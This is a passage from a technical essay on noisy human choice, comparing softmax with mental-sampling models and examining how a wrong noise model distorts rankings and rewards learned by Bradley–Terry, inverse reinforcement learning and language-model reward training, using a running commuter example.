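The first two rows describe the same pair of gambles, but the second row lists some outcomes in two parts. Under cumulative prospect theory, splitting outcomes this way cannot make a difference, yet the majority switched. In the third row, the first gamble dominates the second, but most people rejected it.

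Stray attention can account for both results. Suppose a stray thought is equally likely to land on any listed outcome, and utility is linear in money. In the third row, stray thoughts average about $41 for the first gamble and $66 for the second, because the second lists two large prizes and the first only one. The true averages differ by only 40 cents, so the dominated gamble looks better on average once about 1.6% of thoughts stray. The effect of splitting outcomes has a similar explanation. In the first row, stray thoughts average $75 for the first gamble and $53.50 for the second, while in the second row the average is slightly higher for the second gamble.

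Kellen and colleagues list nine such choices. Extended decision field theory correctly predicts the majority choice in all nine, though its predictions miss the observed shares by 11 percentage points on average. It also gave the best account of the data in their own experiment, which included many other gambles. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise, because the three models also disagree about how people value gambles. A softmax rule attached to a better theory of value might have done better than it did with cumulative prospect theory. However, Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, find that adding random noise to a theory that obeys the independence axiom of expected utility (a different condition from IIA) cannot explain how most people depart from that axiom.

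### Local sampling

In the first two samplers, each draw is independent of the last. But one thought tends to lead to a similar one, and local sampling builds on this. The best-known method is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which statisticians use to draw from distributions too complicated to write out in full. It works like this:

1. Start from some possibility, such as a morning when the valley road saved ten minutes.
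2. Propose a small random change to it.
3. If the new possibility is more probable than the current one, move to it.
4. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay put.
5. Record where you are as the next sample, and return to step 2.

Suppose the commuter's time savings are normally distributed with a mean of ten minutes and a standard deviation of twenty. If she is thinking of a ten-minute saving and the proposal is thirty minutes, the proposal is exp(−½) times as likely, so she moves to it with probability 61%. Over many steps, she visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. But a small set of samples depends on where she started, and nearby samples resemble one another, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent draws.

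*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a model of judgment. The model uses a variant of the method that runs several chains at once, some of which move more freely. Occasional swaps between chains allow large jumps. Sanborn and colleagues report that this variant reproduces the jumps and long-lasting correlations in people's repeated estimates.

The model then turns samples into answers. For example, a person might glimpse a cloud of dots and have to judge whether there were more than 25. Each sample is a possible number of dots. She keeps sampling until enough samples favour one answer, and the number of samples determines how long she takes. Her confidence is the share of samples that favour her answer, after adding one imaginary sample to each side. If three out of four samples favour it, her confidence is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%.

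Response times provide a test that choices alone do not. If people sampled independently until one option led, which is the rule that reproduces softmax exactly, right and wrong choices would take equally long, but in experiments their times differ. Correlated samples make errors slower than correct answers under some conditions, as is also seen in people.

All of this evidence concerns estimates and perceptual judgments. Sanborn and colleagues say they have not yet extended the model to preferences, so for now the evidence supports sampling in choices between gambles or roads only by analogy.

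### Predicting choices between gambles

Prediction contests give a rougher but broader test. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a contest with 270 choice problems. The baseline was BEAST ("best estimate and sampling tools"), a model that combines an option's expected value with the average of a few mental samples. It draws some of these samples in biased ways, such as by treating all outcomes as equally likely.

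Plonsky and colleagues score a model by the number of people whose average choice would predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. On 48 new problems without feedback, BEAST scored 15.2 and a version of cumulative prospect theory with random error scored 7.2. Decision by Sampling, in which people judge an amount by how it ranks among amounts they recall, scored 3.2, so sampling alone does not guarantee good predictions. BEAST was trained on more data than the other models and also uses expected values, so its higher score does not show how much its samples contribute.

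The winning entry in the contest fed BEAST's predictions and components to a machine-learning algorithm and scored 23.7 on the full set of test problems. A purely psychological model based largely on BEAST came second with 22.7, while the only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth.

### The dispute over small samples

A series of papers in *Judgment and Decision Making* between 2020 and 2022 debated whether the data require small samples at all. In the original experiments, by Yakobi, Cohen, Naveh and Erev, 246 people chose repeatedly among three buttons and learned from the payoffs. One group had these options:

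- a safe button that paid 0.6 every time
- a moderately risky button that paid 2 minus a tax with probability 97%, and otherwise lost 20
- a reckless button that paid 1.5 with probability 94%, and otherwise lost 20.

Raising the tax from 0.4 to 0.8 made the safe button the best on average, but it pushed many people to the reckless button, and accidents rose from 2.6% to 3.8% of trials. Small samples explain this, because in a sample without an accident the reckless button pays 1.5 and the taxed one only 1.2.

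Spektor and Wulff replied in 2021 that a person who keeps just one running value for each button could behave in the same way. After each trial she updates it by

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest payoff

She then presses the button with the highest value, except that with probability ε she presses one at random. Here α is the learning rate, not the curvature of utility. When Spektor and Wulff fitted the model to each person, about 32% had an α between 0.85 and 1, so they reacted to little more than the latest payoff. On this reading, the reckless choices came from a minority of people who were extremely short-sighted.

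In *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), who had all co-written the original study, then compared the two ideas. Their sampling model kept the random presses but replaced the running value with the average of a few random past trials. They fitted both models to each person's choices at one or two tax levels and predicted the same person's choices at another. The sampling model predicted better for 64% of participants.

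The sampling model also got the effect of the latest payoff about right. People were typically 16 percentage points more likely to press a button just after it had paid best than at other times. The updating model predicted a difference of 41 points.

Sampling was modestly more accurate overall than updating. The scores of Erev and colleagues, converted to a typical probability for the button the person pressed, come to about 41% for sampling and 36% for updating, while guessing at random among the three buttons would give 33%. Both models also underestimate how often people repeat their previous choice. In the second of the two original studies, participants did so about 80% of the time. A rule that repeats the last choice with that probability, and otherwise picks one of the other two buttons at random, would give a typical probability of about 53% in that study.

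The winning model also includes substantial response noise. When Erev and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to each group, they estimated samples of 10 or 20 past trials and a 30% chance of pressing a button at random. Those random presses ignore value, and neither side tried a softmax rule instead. The exchange therefore favours random recall over a running average as an account of how people form values, but softmax might still describe the remaining noise.

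Erev and colleagues use a thought experiment to illustrate a limit of their own sampling model. One button always pays nothing, and the other repeats a cycle of four losses of 1 followed by a gain of 4. Almost anyone would notice the pattern and press the second button on trial 100, but the model gives that only a 29% chance. They suggest that people look for the past experiences most similar to the present one, and that this resembles random sampling only when similarity is hard to judge. If they are right, some of what the model treats as random recall would be selective recall that the experimenter cannot follow.

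## When a wrong noise model changes the reward that is learned

A reward learner that assumes softmax may misunderstand how people choose and still learn something useful, depending on what it gets wrong.

- **Wrong scale.** The learner puts the options in the right order but misjudges the gaps between them. This is harmless if it only uses the ranking.
- **Wrong ranking.** The learner rates a worse option above a better one, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.
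- **False confidence.** The learner is surer of its estimate than the data justify.

A learner that wrongly treats choices as independent can be too confident about the reward. Consider the commuter who took the valley road on 84 mornings out of 100. If her choices are independent, a 95% interval for βΔ runs from about 1.1 to 2.2, so the valley road is clearly better. If the hundred choices carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval should run from about 0 to 3.4, and the learner can hardly rule out that the roads are equally good.

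### One link for every pair

The function that turns a utility gap into a choice probability is called the link. Softmax assumes a logistic link, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the sampling formula gives a normal one. Let F be the true link, so that a person chooses option i over option j with probability F(uᵢ − uⱼ). Suppose that F is increasing and symmetric, meaning that F(−x) = 1 − F(x), that every pair shares it, and that the person faces each pair n times. Option i then wins on average

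Wᵢ = n Σⱼ F(uᵢ − uⱼ), with the sum over the other options.

If we add n/2 to every option's total, as if each option had also been compared with itself, every total becomes a sum over the same options. This sum increases with uᵢ, so better options win more often.

The Bradley–Terry fit chooses scores sᵢ that make the data most probable. At the maximum, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

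Wᵢ = n Σⱼ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

By the same argument, options with more wins get higher scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result for balanced schedules. Together, the two steps show that with enough data the learner recovers the true order, even with the wrong link.

The learned rewards can still be scaled wrongly, by a factor that depends on the size of the gap. With σ = 2 and four recalled days, the commuter takes the better road with probability Φ(Δ). A gap of Δ = 1 gives log-odds of 1.67 and a gap of Δ = 2 gives 3.76, so a softmax learner that sees each pair separately estimates that the larger gap is 2.25 times the smaller. If it can then risk losing 1 unit for a chance of gaining 2, it will accept a 31% chance of success, although the gamble breaks even at 33%.

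### Unequal numbers of comparisons

When some pairs are compared more often than others, the number of wins no longer determines how the options rank, because an option can win often by being compared with weak ones. Bradley–Terry corrects for this, but the correction depends on its link function, which maps reward differences to choice probabilities.

Suppose road B is 20 minutes slower than road A, road C is 11 minutes slower than A, and road D is 11 minutes slower than C. The learner sees only choices between A and B, A and C, and C and D. Under the same normal link, the commuter takes A over B 97.7% of the time, so the learner puts B's reward 3.76 below A's. She takes the faster road in each of the other pairs 86.4% of the time, so the learner puts D's reward 1.85 + 1.85 = 3.70 below A's. It therefore ranks D above B, although D is two minutes slower, and more data from these three pairs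 would not correct the error.

The error is small here because the normal and logistic links are so similar. If D were more than about 22.3 minutes slower than A, the learner would get the order right. A link that differed more from the logistic would cause larger errors.

One remedy is to give every pair equal weight, however often it appears in the data. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines scores for comparing language models this way. With K models, each model's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by K. These scores keep the true order under any shared, increasing and symmetric link, but they require an estimate for every pair, including pairs like B and D that were never compared.

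Another remedy is to learn the link function, which maps score differences to win probabilities. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between fitting the scores and fitting an increasing link function. This improved predictions and rankings on synthetic data and on football, baseball and tennis results.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) gives conditions under which choices determine utilities up to scale when the link is unknown. The data must include triples of options in which every pair is compared, and the utility gaps must cover a continuous range. If the gaps x, y and x + y all occur, any distortion m of the gaps must satisfy m(x + y) = m(x) + m(y), and the only increasing functions that do so everywhere multiply by a constant. The commuter's choices among the four roads include no such triple. If she also chose between A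 and D, she would take A with log-odds of 4.26 instead of the predicted 3.70, and the mismatch would show that the learner's link was wrong.

### Rewards built from features

Reward learners often assume that utility is a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and scenery, and estimate the weights. In 1983, Paul Ruud found conditions under which assuming the wrong link function in a discrete choice model changes only the overall scale of the estimated weights. Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan found such conditions for regression more generally in 1989.

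Let x be the difference in features between two options, with the order of the options random, and let t = w·x be the true utility gap. The learner looks for weights v that minimize its average loss, which for the logistic link is a convex function of v·x. The argument has three steps:

1. If every pair shares one link, the choice depends on x only through t. Once t is known, the remaining variation in x says nothing more about the choice.
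2. Because the loss is convex, replacing v·x by its average among all pairs with the same t cannot increase the expected loss.
3. Suppose the average of x, given t, is proportional to t. Then the average of v·x is c × t for some constant c, and the learner can produce exactly this prediction by using the weights c × w.

The best weights are therefore the true ones multiplied by c, which is positive if the link is increasing. The condition in step 3 concerns only the features. It holds for every w if the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, or another distribution with elliptical contours.

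A hand-designed set of comparisons can easily violate it. Suppose the commuter values a unit of time and a unit of scenery equally. Half of her choices are between roads that differ only in time, by 2 units, and half are between roads that differ only in scenery, by 1 unit. Under the normal link, the learner gives time a weight of 3.76/2 = 1.88 and scenery a weight of 1.67. It overvalues time by about 13% relative to scenery, so it would recommend a road that is 1 unit faster over one that is 1.1 units more scenic, even though she would prefer the more scenic road.

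### Noise that depends on the pair

All these results assume that a given gap produces the same choice probability in every pair. In the sampling model, σ can vary between pairs, and this can reverse the ranking even when the schedule is balanced.

Suppose a motorway is on average one minute faster than a back road and eleven minutes faster than a coast road. Daily travel times have a standard deviation of 40 minutes on the motorway and 10 minutes on the other two. The commuter recalls four separate days for each road, and the learner sees 100 choices between each pair of roads.

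| Pair | Gap in minutes | σ | Share taking the faster road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway against back road | 1 | 4.12 | 51.9% |
| Motorway against coast road | 11 | 4.12 | 70.3% |
| Back road against coast road | 10 | 1.41 | 92.1% |

In every pair, she takes the faster road more than half the time. But she chooses the back road about 140 times in total and the motorway 122 times, because the motorway's unpredictable traffic often leads her to take the coast road instead. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the back road first and predicts that she would take it over the motorway 57% of the time, when she actually does so 48% of the time.

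The learner can also rank options in the wrong order when two of them share errors. Suppose a second road runs beside the first and is one minute slower. The same traffic slows both, so the daily difference between their times has a standard deviation of only one minute. If she compares the roads on the same four days, she takes the faster one 97.7% of the time, as often as she would if the roads were unrelated and 20 minutes apart. Now suppose a third road is four minutes slower than the first, and its daily difference from each of the other two has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If she chooses 100 times between each pair, the three roads win about 163, 64 and 73 times. The third road wins more often than the second, so the learner ranks it higher, although it is three minutes slower.

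In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) construct a similar failure while studying how to rank robot control programs. Two of the programs either complete a task or score zero, one succeeding with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7. A third always earns partial credit of 0.8 or 0.9. Each comparison takes one result from each program, and the higher score wins. A person who samples once per option would choose by the same rule, though no person takes part in these comparisons.

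The third program has the highest average, 0.85, but the second completes the task 70% of the time and beats the third whenever it does. The second also beats the first 70% of the time if ties are broken at random, so Bradley–Terry ranks the second highest. Badithela and colleagues tried one variant of the fit on 1,000 comparisons at a time, with a correction meant to keep the chance of any ranking error below 5%. This variant gave a confident but wrong ranking in five of six runs and no complete ranking in the other.

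This failure depends on the small sample. If each comparison averaged two results per program, the third program would beat the second 51% of the time and the first 91% of the time, and its total would be the highest. The motorway example is different because the commuter already chooses the better road in each pair more than half the time.

Mental sampling can produce circular preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which studies when preference learning works despite a false Bradley–Terry assumption, points out that no single reward score can capture such preferences. For example, suppose option A pays 2, 4 or 9, option B pays 1, 6 or 8, and option C pays 3, 5 or 7, with equal chances. A person who imagines one payoff from each option in a pair and picks the larger will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 56% of the time, although all three options pay 5 on average. If every pair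 is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry correctly gives the options equal scores. If the learner never sees A compared with C, it ranks A highest and C lowest.

Treating choices as independent when they are not mainly produces false confidence in the learned reward, but in a short record, a mistake the person keeps repeating can also look like a preference.

### Which departures from softmax are tolerable

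*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies the problem more generally, for methods that infer rewards from sequences of actions. It assumes unlimited data and asks when every reward that explains the behaviour is equivalent to the true one. Its weaker standard of equivalence requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for acting in every situation. Its stronger standard requires them to put all policies in the same order.

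A softmax learner meets the weaker standard if the person takes every action with positive probability and takes the optimal actions most often. It meets the stronger standard only if the person follows softmax with a different β. A learner that makes wrong assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes, or about how much the person discounts the future, generally fails to meet even the weaker standard.

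A commuter whose averages are roughly normal satisfies the weaker condition for any pair of roads, whatever their σ. She fails it when payoffs are lopsided. For example, the valley road was usually ten minutes faster but occasionally five hours slower, and she wrongly took it 95% of the time.

This is consistent with the motorway example. Skalse and Abate assume that the learner's model can reproduce the observed behaviour exactly, which is possible if a road's reward can change from one menu to the next. In the motorway example, each road has a single score, and no set of scores reproduces all three observed percentages. Using a single score per road helps a learner generalize, but it also makes the learner trade off errors between the pairs, and here the resulting scores put the roads in the wrong order.

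Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. For any dataset of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a hypothetical person who stays as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation, yet whose data lead to an error in the reward parameters, measured by squared distance, that is more than half the largest possible. They do this by changing the person's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the actions in the dataset.

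They consider such a person unlikely, and prove a reassuring bound for better-behaved ones:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

Here c is the minimum curvature that the log-probability of an action must have as the reward parameters change, under both the true and the assumed behaviour. Whether a sampling commuter meets this condition depends on what the learner is estimating. If it is estimating a scenery bonus that is the same every day, the normal formula has enough curvature over any limited range. But if it is estimating the overall size of her payoffs, which doesn't affect a sampler's choices, the curvature is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

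### Experiments with biased choosers

Hong and colleagues tested their bound in three small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They simulated people who misjudged how their actions would turn out or cared too little about the future, and, in Lunar Lander, people who were still learning to play. They also trained a program to imitate ten real players. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model got closer to the players' behaviour, and there was no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the reward. But the unknown reward in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so we can learn little from them about ranking many options.

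Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a learner with the wrong model of human choice can make worse inferences about the reward than if it had ignored the behaviour altogether. They simulated people with various biases in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. The learner had 64 candidate rewards and assumed softmax choice with β = 10.

The measure was log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over 64 rewards scores ln 64, or about 4.16. It can do worse only by becoming confident in wrong answers, so this experiment captures false confidence as well as bias. Since β stayed fixed, some of the loss may come from a β that was too high for the people in question. Knowing the type of bias without its exact strength was often enough to do much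 better than assuming softmax.

Two of the biases resemble effects of sampling. Chan and colleagues model optimism by multiplying each outcome's probability by a factor that grows with its value, much as a person might recall good outcomes too often. They model the illusion of control by overstating the probability of likely outcomes and understating that of unlikely ones, as a small sample usually does. But both biases distort the probabilities in the same way every time, whereas a sampler's error changes from one sample to the next.

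A learner could try to infer the bias from the data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated people who were short-sighted, over- or underconfident, or inconsistent about the future. Learning the bias helped somewhat, but the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit. They also cite a proof that the task is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable way of planning.

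None of these experiments simulated a person who chooses by sampling outcomes. They show that systematic biases can mislead a softmax learner, but they don't measure how much damage sampling noise would do.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models commonly fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that the reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking of responses, and that Bradley–Terry can do this. A correct ranking is enough if the system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

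Training a model on the rewards depends on more than their order. The usual goal is to raise the average reward without moving too far from the original model. In the most common version, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/b), where b depends on how far the model may move. Kallus shows that adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change this policy, and neither does rescaling them if the permitted distance stays fixed. But stretching some gaps between rewards more than others changes the relative probabilities of the responses, even if the order of the rewards stays the same.

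Kallus tested the effect of a wrong link on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preferences with a logistic link built in. He simulated choices from a mixture of two shifted logistic curves:

P = ½ σ(4(u − s)) + ½ σ(4(u + s))

where u is the reward gap and s controls the departure from softmax. At s = 0 the link is logistic. At s = 1.5, a response that is better by 1 unit wins only 56% of the time, while one that is better by 2 units wins 94% of the time. In 1,000 runs with 1,000 comparisons each, DPO did well at s = 0 and deteriorated as s grew. A method that estimated the link did best throughout.

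A smaller experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave results in the same direction. It used 5,000 prompts and four runs, with another reward model in place of human judges, and Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively. Both experiments also depart from softmax much more than a switch from logistic to normal noise would.

Kallus's theory and simulated choosers both use the same link for every pair. Learning that link would not fix the motorway example. The commuter chooses the motorway over the back road more often than not, so any scores that fit must put the motorway higher. An increasing link would then predict that the motorway beats the coast road more often than the back road does. In fact, the motorway beats the coast road 70% of the time, and the back road beats the coast road 92% of the time.

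## Whether higher stakes reduce mistakes

Suppose the commuter starts a job that docks her pay for lateness, so every minute on the road matters ten times as much. Traffic on the two roads hasn't changed, but the utility gap between them grows from 1 to 10 and the spread from 2 to 20.

Softmax multiplies utility by β, so with β still at 1.67 the log-odds rise from 1.67 to 16.7. She now takes the slower road about once in 18 million mornings. The sampling formula divides the gap by the spread, and the factor of ten cancels:

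P(valley) = Φ(√k × 10Δ / 10σ) = Φ(√k Δ / σ)

If she still recalls four days, she takes the valley road on 84% of mornings, as before, even though each mistake is now ten times as bad for her. The higher stakes also make no difference if she counts which road was faster more often, because multiplying the payoffs doesn't change which road was faster on any given day. A reward learner that keeps β = 1.67 from before she changed jobs would infer the same gap of 1 from the same 84%, which implies that ten minutes matter no more to her than before.

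The softmax prediction depends on how utility grows with payoffs. If utility is the square root of money, multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies the log-odds by only about 3.2. If utility is the logarithm of money, the same change adds a constant to every option's utility, so softmax predicts no change in choices. With a fixed number of mental samples, the prediction is the same whether utility is linear, square-root or logarithmic.

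Some sampling models predict more mistakes at higher stakes. In decision field theory, if the commuter's threshold stays fixed while payoffs grow tenfold, each remembered day moves her preference ten times as far, and one day is usually enough to settle the choice. Her accuracy falls towards 69%, the accuracy of someone who recalls a single day. To keep her original accuracy, she would have to raise the threshold tenfold too.

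### Thinking harder when more is at stake

A person can also respond to higher stakes by recalling more. Suppose that recalling a day costs the commuter 0.03 units of utility, which was worth 18 seconds of travel time in her old job. Suppose also that she knows how large the gap is but not which road is better. If m is the factor by which payoffs have grown, she should choose the k that maximizes

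m × Δ × Φ(√k Δ / σ) − 0.03k

The table shows how often she takes the slower road.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Softmax with β = 1.67 | Sampling, always four days | Sampling, best number of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% (4 days) |
| 2 | 3.4% | 16% | 9.3% (7 days) |
| 10 | 0.000006% | 16% | 2.0% (17 days) |
| 100 | practically never | 16% | 0.2% (33 days) |

If we write z for √k Δ / σ and κ for the cost of recalling a day, the best k satisfies

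φ(z) / z = 2κσ² / (mΔ³)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. When z is large, φ(z)/z is close to the error rate, 1 − Φ(z). At high stakes, mistakes therefore fall roughly in inverse proportion to the stakes, so that ten times the stakes means about a tenth of the mistakes. Under softmax they fall exponentially. To be as accurate as softmax predicts when payoffs are ten times as large, she would have to recall about 112 days, which isn't worth the effort.

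A learner with β fixed at 1.67 would still misjudge her. From her 98% accuracy in the new job, it would infer a gap of about 2.3 units, when the true gap is 10. It would then delay her ten minutes on a working day to save her 25 minutes on a day when time matters as little as it did before the job. She would lose 10 units and gain 2.5.

Higher stakes reduce mistakes only if thinking takes little enough effort. Remembering one day raises her accuracy from 50% to 69%, which is worth 0.19 units in the old job and 1.9 in the new one. If the effort of remembering each day were equivalent to losing 2 units, she would do best to guess in both jobs.

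The effect of higher stakes also depends on what a person gives up by thinking longer. Vul and colleagues count only the time that a sample takes away from later choices. If the reward for every choice is ten times larger, that time is worth ten times as much, so the best number of samples stays the same. In their model, a person should think harder about a choice only when it matters more than the others competing for her time.

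### Stopping when the size of the gap is unknown

People seldom know how much two options differ before they think about them. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, work out when someone in this position should stop thinking. She receives noisy evidence about each option's utility, pays a constant cost per unit of time, and can stop whenever she likes. If she knew the size of the gap, her best rule would be to wait for a fixed lead in the evidence, as in the simple drift-diffusion model. If she has to learn the size as well, she should accept a smaller and smaller difference in expected utility as time passes. A close approximation to the difference she should require after time t is

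1 / (2cα² (1/σ₀² + t/α²)²)

where c is the cost per unit of time, α is the noisiness of the evidence, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of her initial beliefs about each option's utility. If no clear favourite has emerged after a long time, the options are probably close to equal, and she gains little by thinking further.

Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies both α and σ₀ by ten. The required difference becomes 100 times as large, or ten times as large relative to the payoffs. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that multiplying all payoffs and noise by ten has the same effect on behaviour as dividing the cost of time by ten. A person who stops optimally therefore thinks longer and chooses better when more is at stake.

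Among choices with the same stakes, a person's slower choices are less accurate on average, provided her initial beliefs are correct, because she takes longer when the evidence is unclear. A reward learner that treats a long pause as a sign of a careful, reliable choice could therefore be wrong when comparing two decisions of the same importance, even though it could be right when comparing important decisions with trivial ones.

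Important decisions may also get more thought because people start out less sure how much the options differ. For this reason, Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two apartments than between two lunches, even if the utility gap is the same. They also show that almost any stopping rule is optimal if the disutility of thinking can change over time in any way. So if people failed to respond to stakes, that alone would not show that they stop at the wrong time.

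### Varying the spread and the price of information

A change in stakes changes both the spread and the gap, but Busemeyer varied the spread while keeping the gap at 3 cents. The reversal he found rules out softmax and all other simple scalability models, in which each option has one value and the chance of choosing it depends only on those values. In the same experiment, he gave subjects one, two or three seconds to choose and fined them 25 cents for missing the deadline. The table shows how often they took the better option.

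| Standard deviation of the gamble | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 88.5% | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| 50 cents | 67.6% | 63.3% | 59.3% |

If utility is linear in money, the sampling formula fits the top row with about four remembered outcomes at one second and six or seven at three seconds. With the same numbers of outcomes, the formula gives 55% and 56% in the bottom row. People did better than 55% at one second, but did worse when they had three seconds than when they had one.

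Busemeyer suggests that people lean towards a sure gain and away from a sure loss before they recall anything. Since the gambles averaged zero, this lean was always towards the better option, and it mattered less as people recalled more. The explanation fits the results, but he came up with it after seeing them.

In his second experiment, six other people chose between a sure payoff and a ticket from an unfamiliar batch of lottery tickets. They could first inspect as many tickets as they liked, either for free or for 4 cents each. Fudenberg and colleagues' result implies that making information cheaper should have the same effect as raising the stakes. In the rounds where the sure payoff was zero and the batch averaged a gain or loss of 20 cents, people inspected fewer than two tickets on average when they had to pay, and between 10 and 12 when they didn't. Free inspection raised their accuracy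 from 80% to 98% when the tickets' standard deviation was 20 cents, and from 71% to 85% when it was 40 cents.

These results don't fit the idea that people decide in advance how many tickets to inspect. All six subjects adjusted the number to the batch's mean and variance, which they could learn only by inspecting tickets. Busemeyer's sequential-sampling model, in which people inspect tickets until their running preference reaches a threshold, reproduced the choices closely. But he needed eight parameters to fit 36 choice frequencies, and he had to assume that people sometimes forgot to subtract the sure payoff when tickets were free. The subjects saw their samples on a screen, so the experiment shows how people decide how much information to gather, but not whether they generate samples in their heads.

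### Twenty-five studies of probability matching

To test whether people take more mental samples when more is at stake, Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 probability-matching studies that Vulkan had reviewed in 2000. They define the stakes as the extra money, in cents per choice, that a person would expect to earn by always choosing the better lever instead of matching. If that lever is right with probability p, a right choice earns u₊ and a wrong one earns u₋, the definition simplifies to

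stakes = (1 − p)(2p − 1)(u₊ − u₋)

With p = 0.7, 10 cents for a right choice and nothing for a wrong one, the stakes are 1.2 cents.

They treated the exponent L in Luce's rule as the lead a person requires before choosing, and calculated the average number of samples needed to reach it. Someone who chooses the better lever 80% of the time when p = 0.7 has an L of about 1.6 and takes about 2.5 samples. Across the 25 studies, the logarithm of the average number of samples correlated with the logarithm of the stakes at 0.61 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.81).

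If we take the correlation at face value, it is evidence against a fixed sample size, but it doesn't favour sampling over softmax. With β fixed, softmax gives log-odds of β(2p − 1)(u₊ − u₋) in favour of the better lever, so a higher payment raises L under softmax too. The models differ in how steeply accuracy rises with the stakes, which a correlation doesn't measure.

The correlation also has a statistical problem, because the stakes and the estimated number of samples both depend on p. If people chose the better lever 85% of the time in every study, whatever it paid, the method would estimate about 15 samples at p = 0.6 and 2.2 at p = 0.75, even though the same payments produce higher stakes at p = 0.75. Between p = 0.75 and p = 0.9, the stakes and the estimated number of samples both fall. Depending on which values of p the studies used, this could have weakened the correlation or produced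 part of it.

Longer training in the better-paid studies could also explain some of the pattern, because Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy found in 2002 that people come closer to always choosing the better option when they have more training as well as more reward. People may also match probabilities for reasons unrelated to mental sampling. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* attributes matching mainly to people trying out both options and reacting to recent outcomes.

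### Changing the reward within one task

Experiments that change only the reward avoid most of these problems and can also test how steeply accuracy rises with the reward. If information costs are proportional to the fall in entropy, as Matějka and McKay assume, β stays constant and the log-odds of a right answer grow in proportion to the reward. Someone who chooses correctly between two equally likely answers 70% of the time for 10 points should therefore do so about 97% of the time for 40 points.

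Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, find that people are more attentive when the reward is larger, but not in the way that entropy costs imply. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* reports that mistakes respond less to incentives than the entropy-cost model predicts. A sampler who chooses how many samples (k) to draw would show the same weak response, but so would people with many other attention costs.

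Rewards and penalties also have different effects. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* describes an experiment in which people completed as many trials as they could in a fixed interval. When right answers earned more, people answered faster but no more accurately. When wrong answers cost more, they slowed down and made fewer mistakes. A softmax rule that compares the payoffs of a right and a wrong answer cannot explain this difference, because a larger reward and a larger penalty both widen the gap between the two payoffs.

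Vul and colleagues' model, in which each sample takes time, accounts for the effects on accuracy. When mistakes carry no penalty, a larger reward doesn't change the best number of samples, but adding a penalty can increase it. The model does not explain why larger rewards made people faster without making them less accurate.

Incentives may reduce mistakes by improving the evidence itself. *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (2021) reviews experiments in which rewarded participants were more accurate and had less variable response times. Less noise in the evidence could explain both results, for instance if people's minds wandered less. In the sampling formula, halving σ improves accuracy as much as quadrupling k, so researchers cannot tell from choices alone which has changed. Response times help to distinguish them, since extra samples take time. In *Incentive motivation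 improves numerosity discrimination*, people judging numbers of objects responded more slowly on rewarded trials and waited for stronger evidence, as they would if they were taking more samples. They had plenty of time, though, and speed mattered little in that task.

Evidence about preferences is more limited. *Risk as Challenge* (2019) cites a 1989 experiment by Camerer in which people who played a gamble for real chose no more reliably than people who did not. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* reports on 221 people who chose between rewards available at different times. In the best-fitting model, which had only moderate support, the amount of noise in their choices depended on the size of the rewards, unlike in softmax with a fixed β.

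Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested the largest change in stakes in *Cognitive Biases*, raising payments by a factor of 100, to more than a month's income. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks that tested for four well-known errors, such as ignoring base rates and relying on a misleading first number. With very high stakes, the students took 40% longer to respond but did only slightly better, if at all. Softmax with a fixed β predicts that someone who is right 60% of the time at ordinary stakes would almost never be wrong at a hundred times the stakes. Even if utility were the square root of money, she would still be right 98% of the time.

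The result doesn't count against sampling in the same way, because these tasks were designed to produce systematic errors, and extra samples reduce only random ones. A commuter who remembers only the good days on the valley road can still overrate it after recalling forty of them instead of four.

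## Why the fitted rationality coefficient changes from task to task

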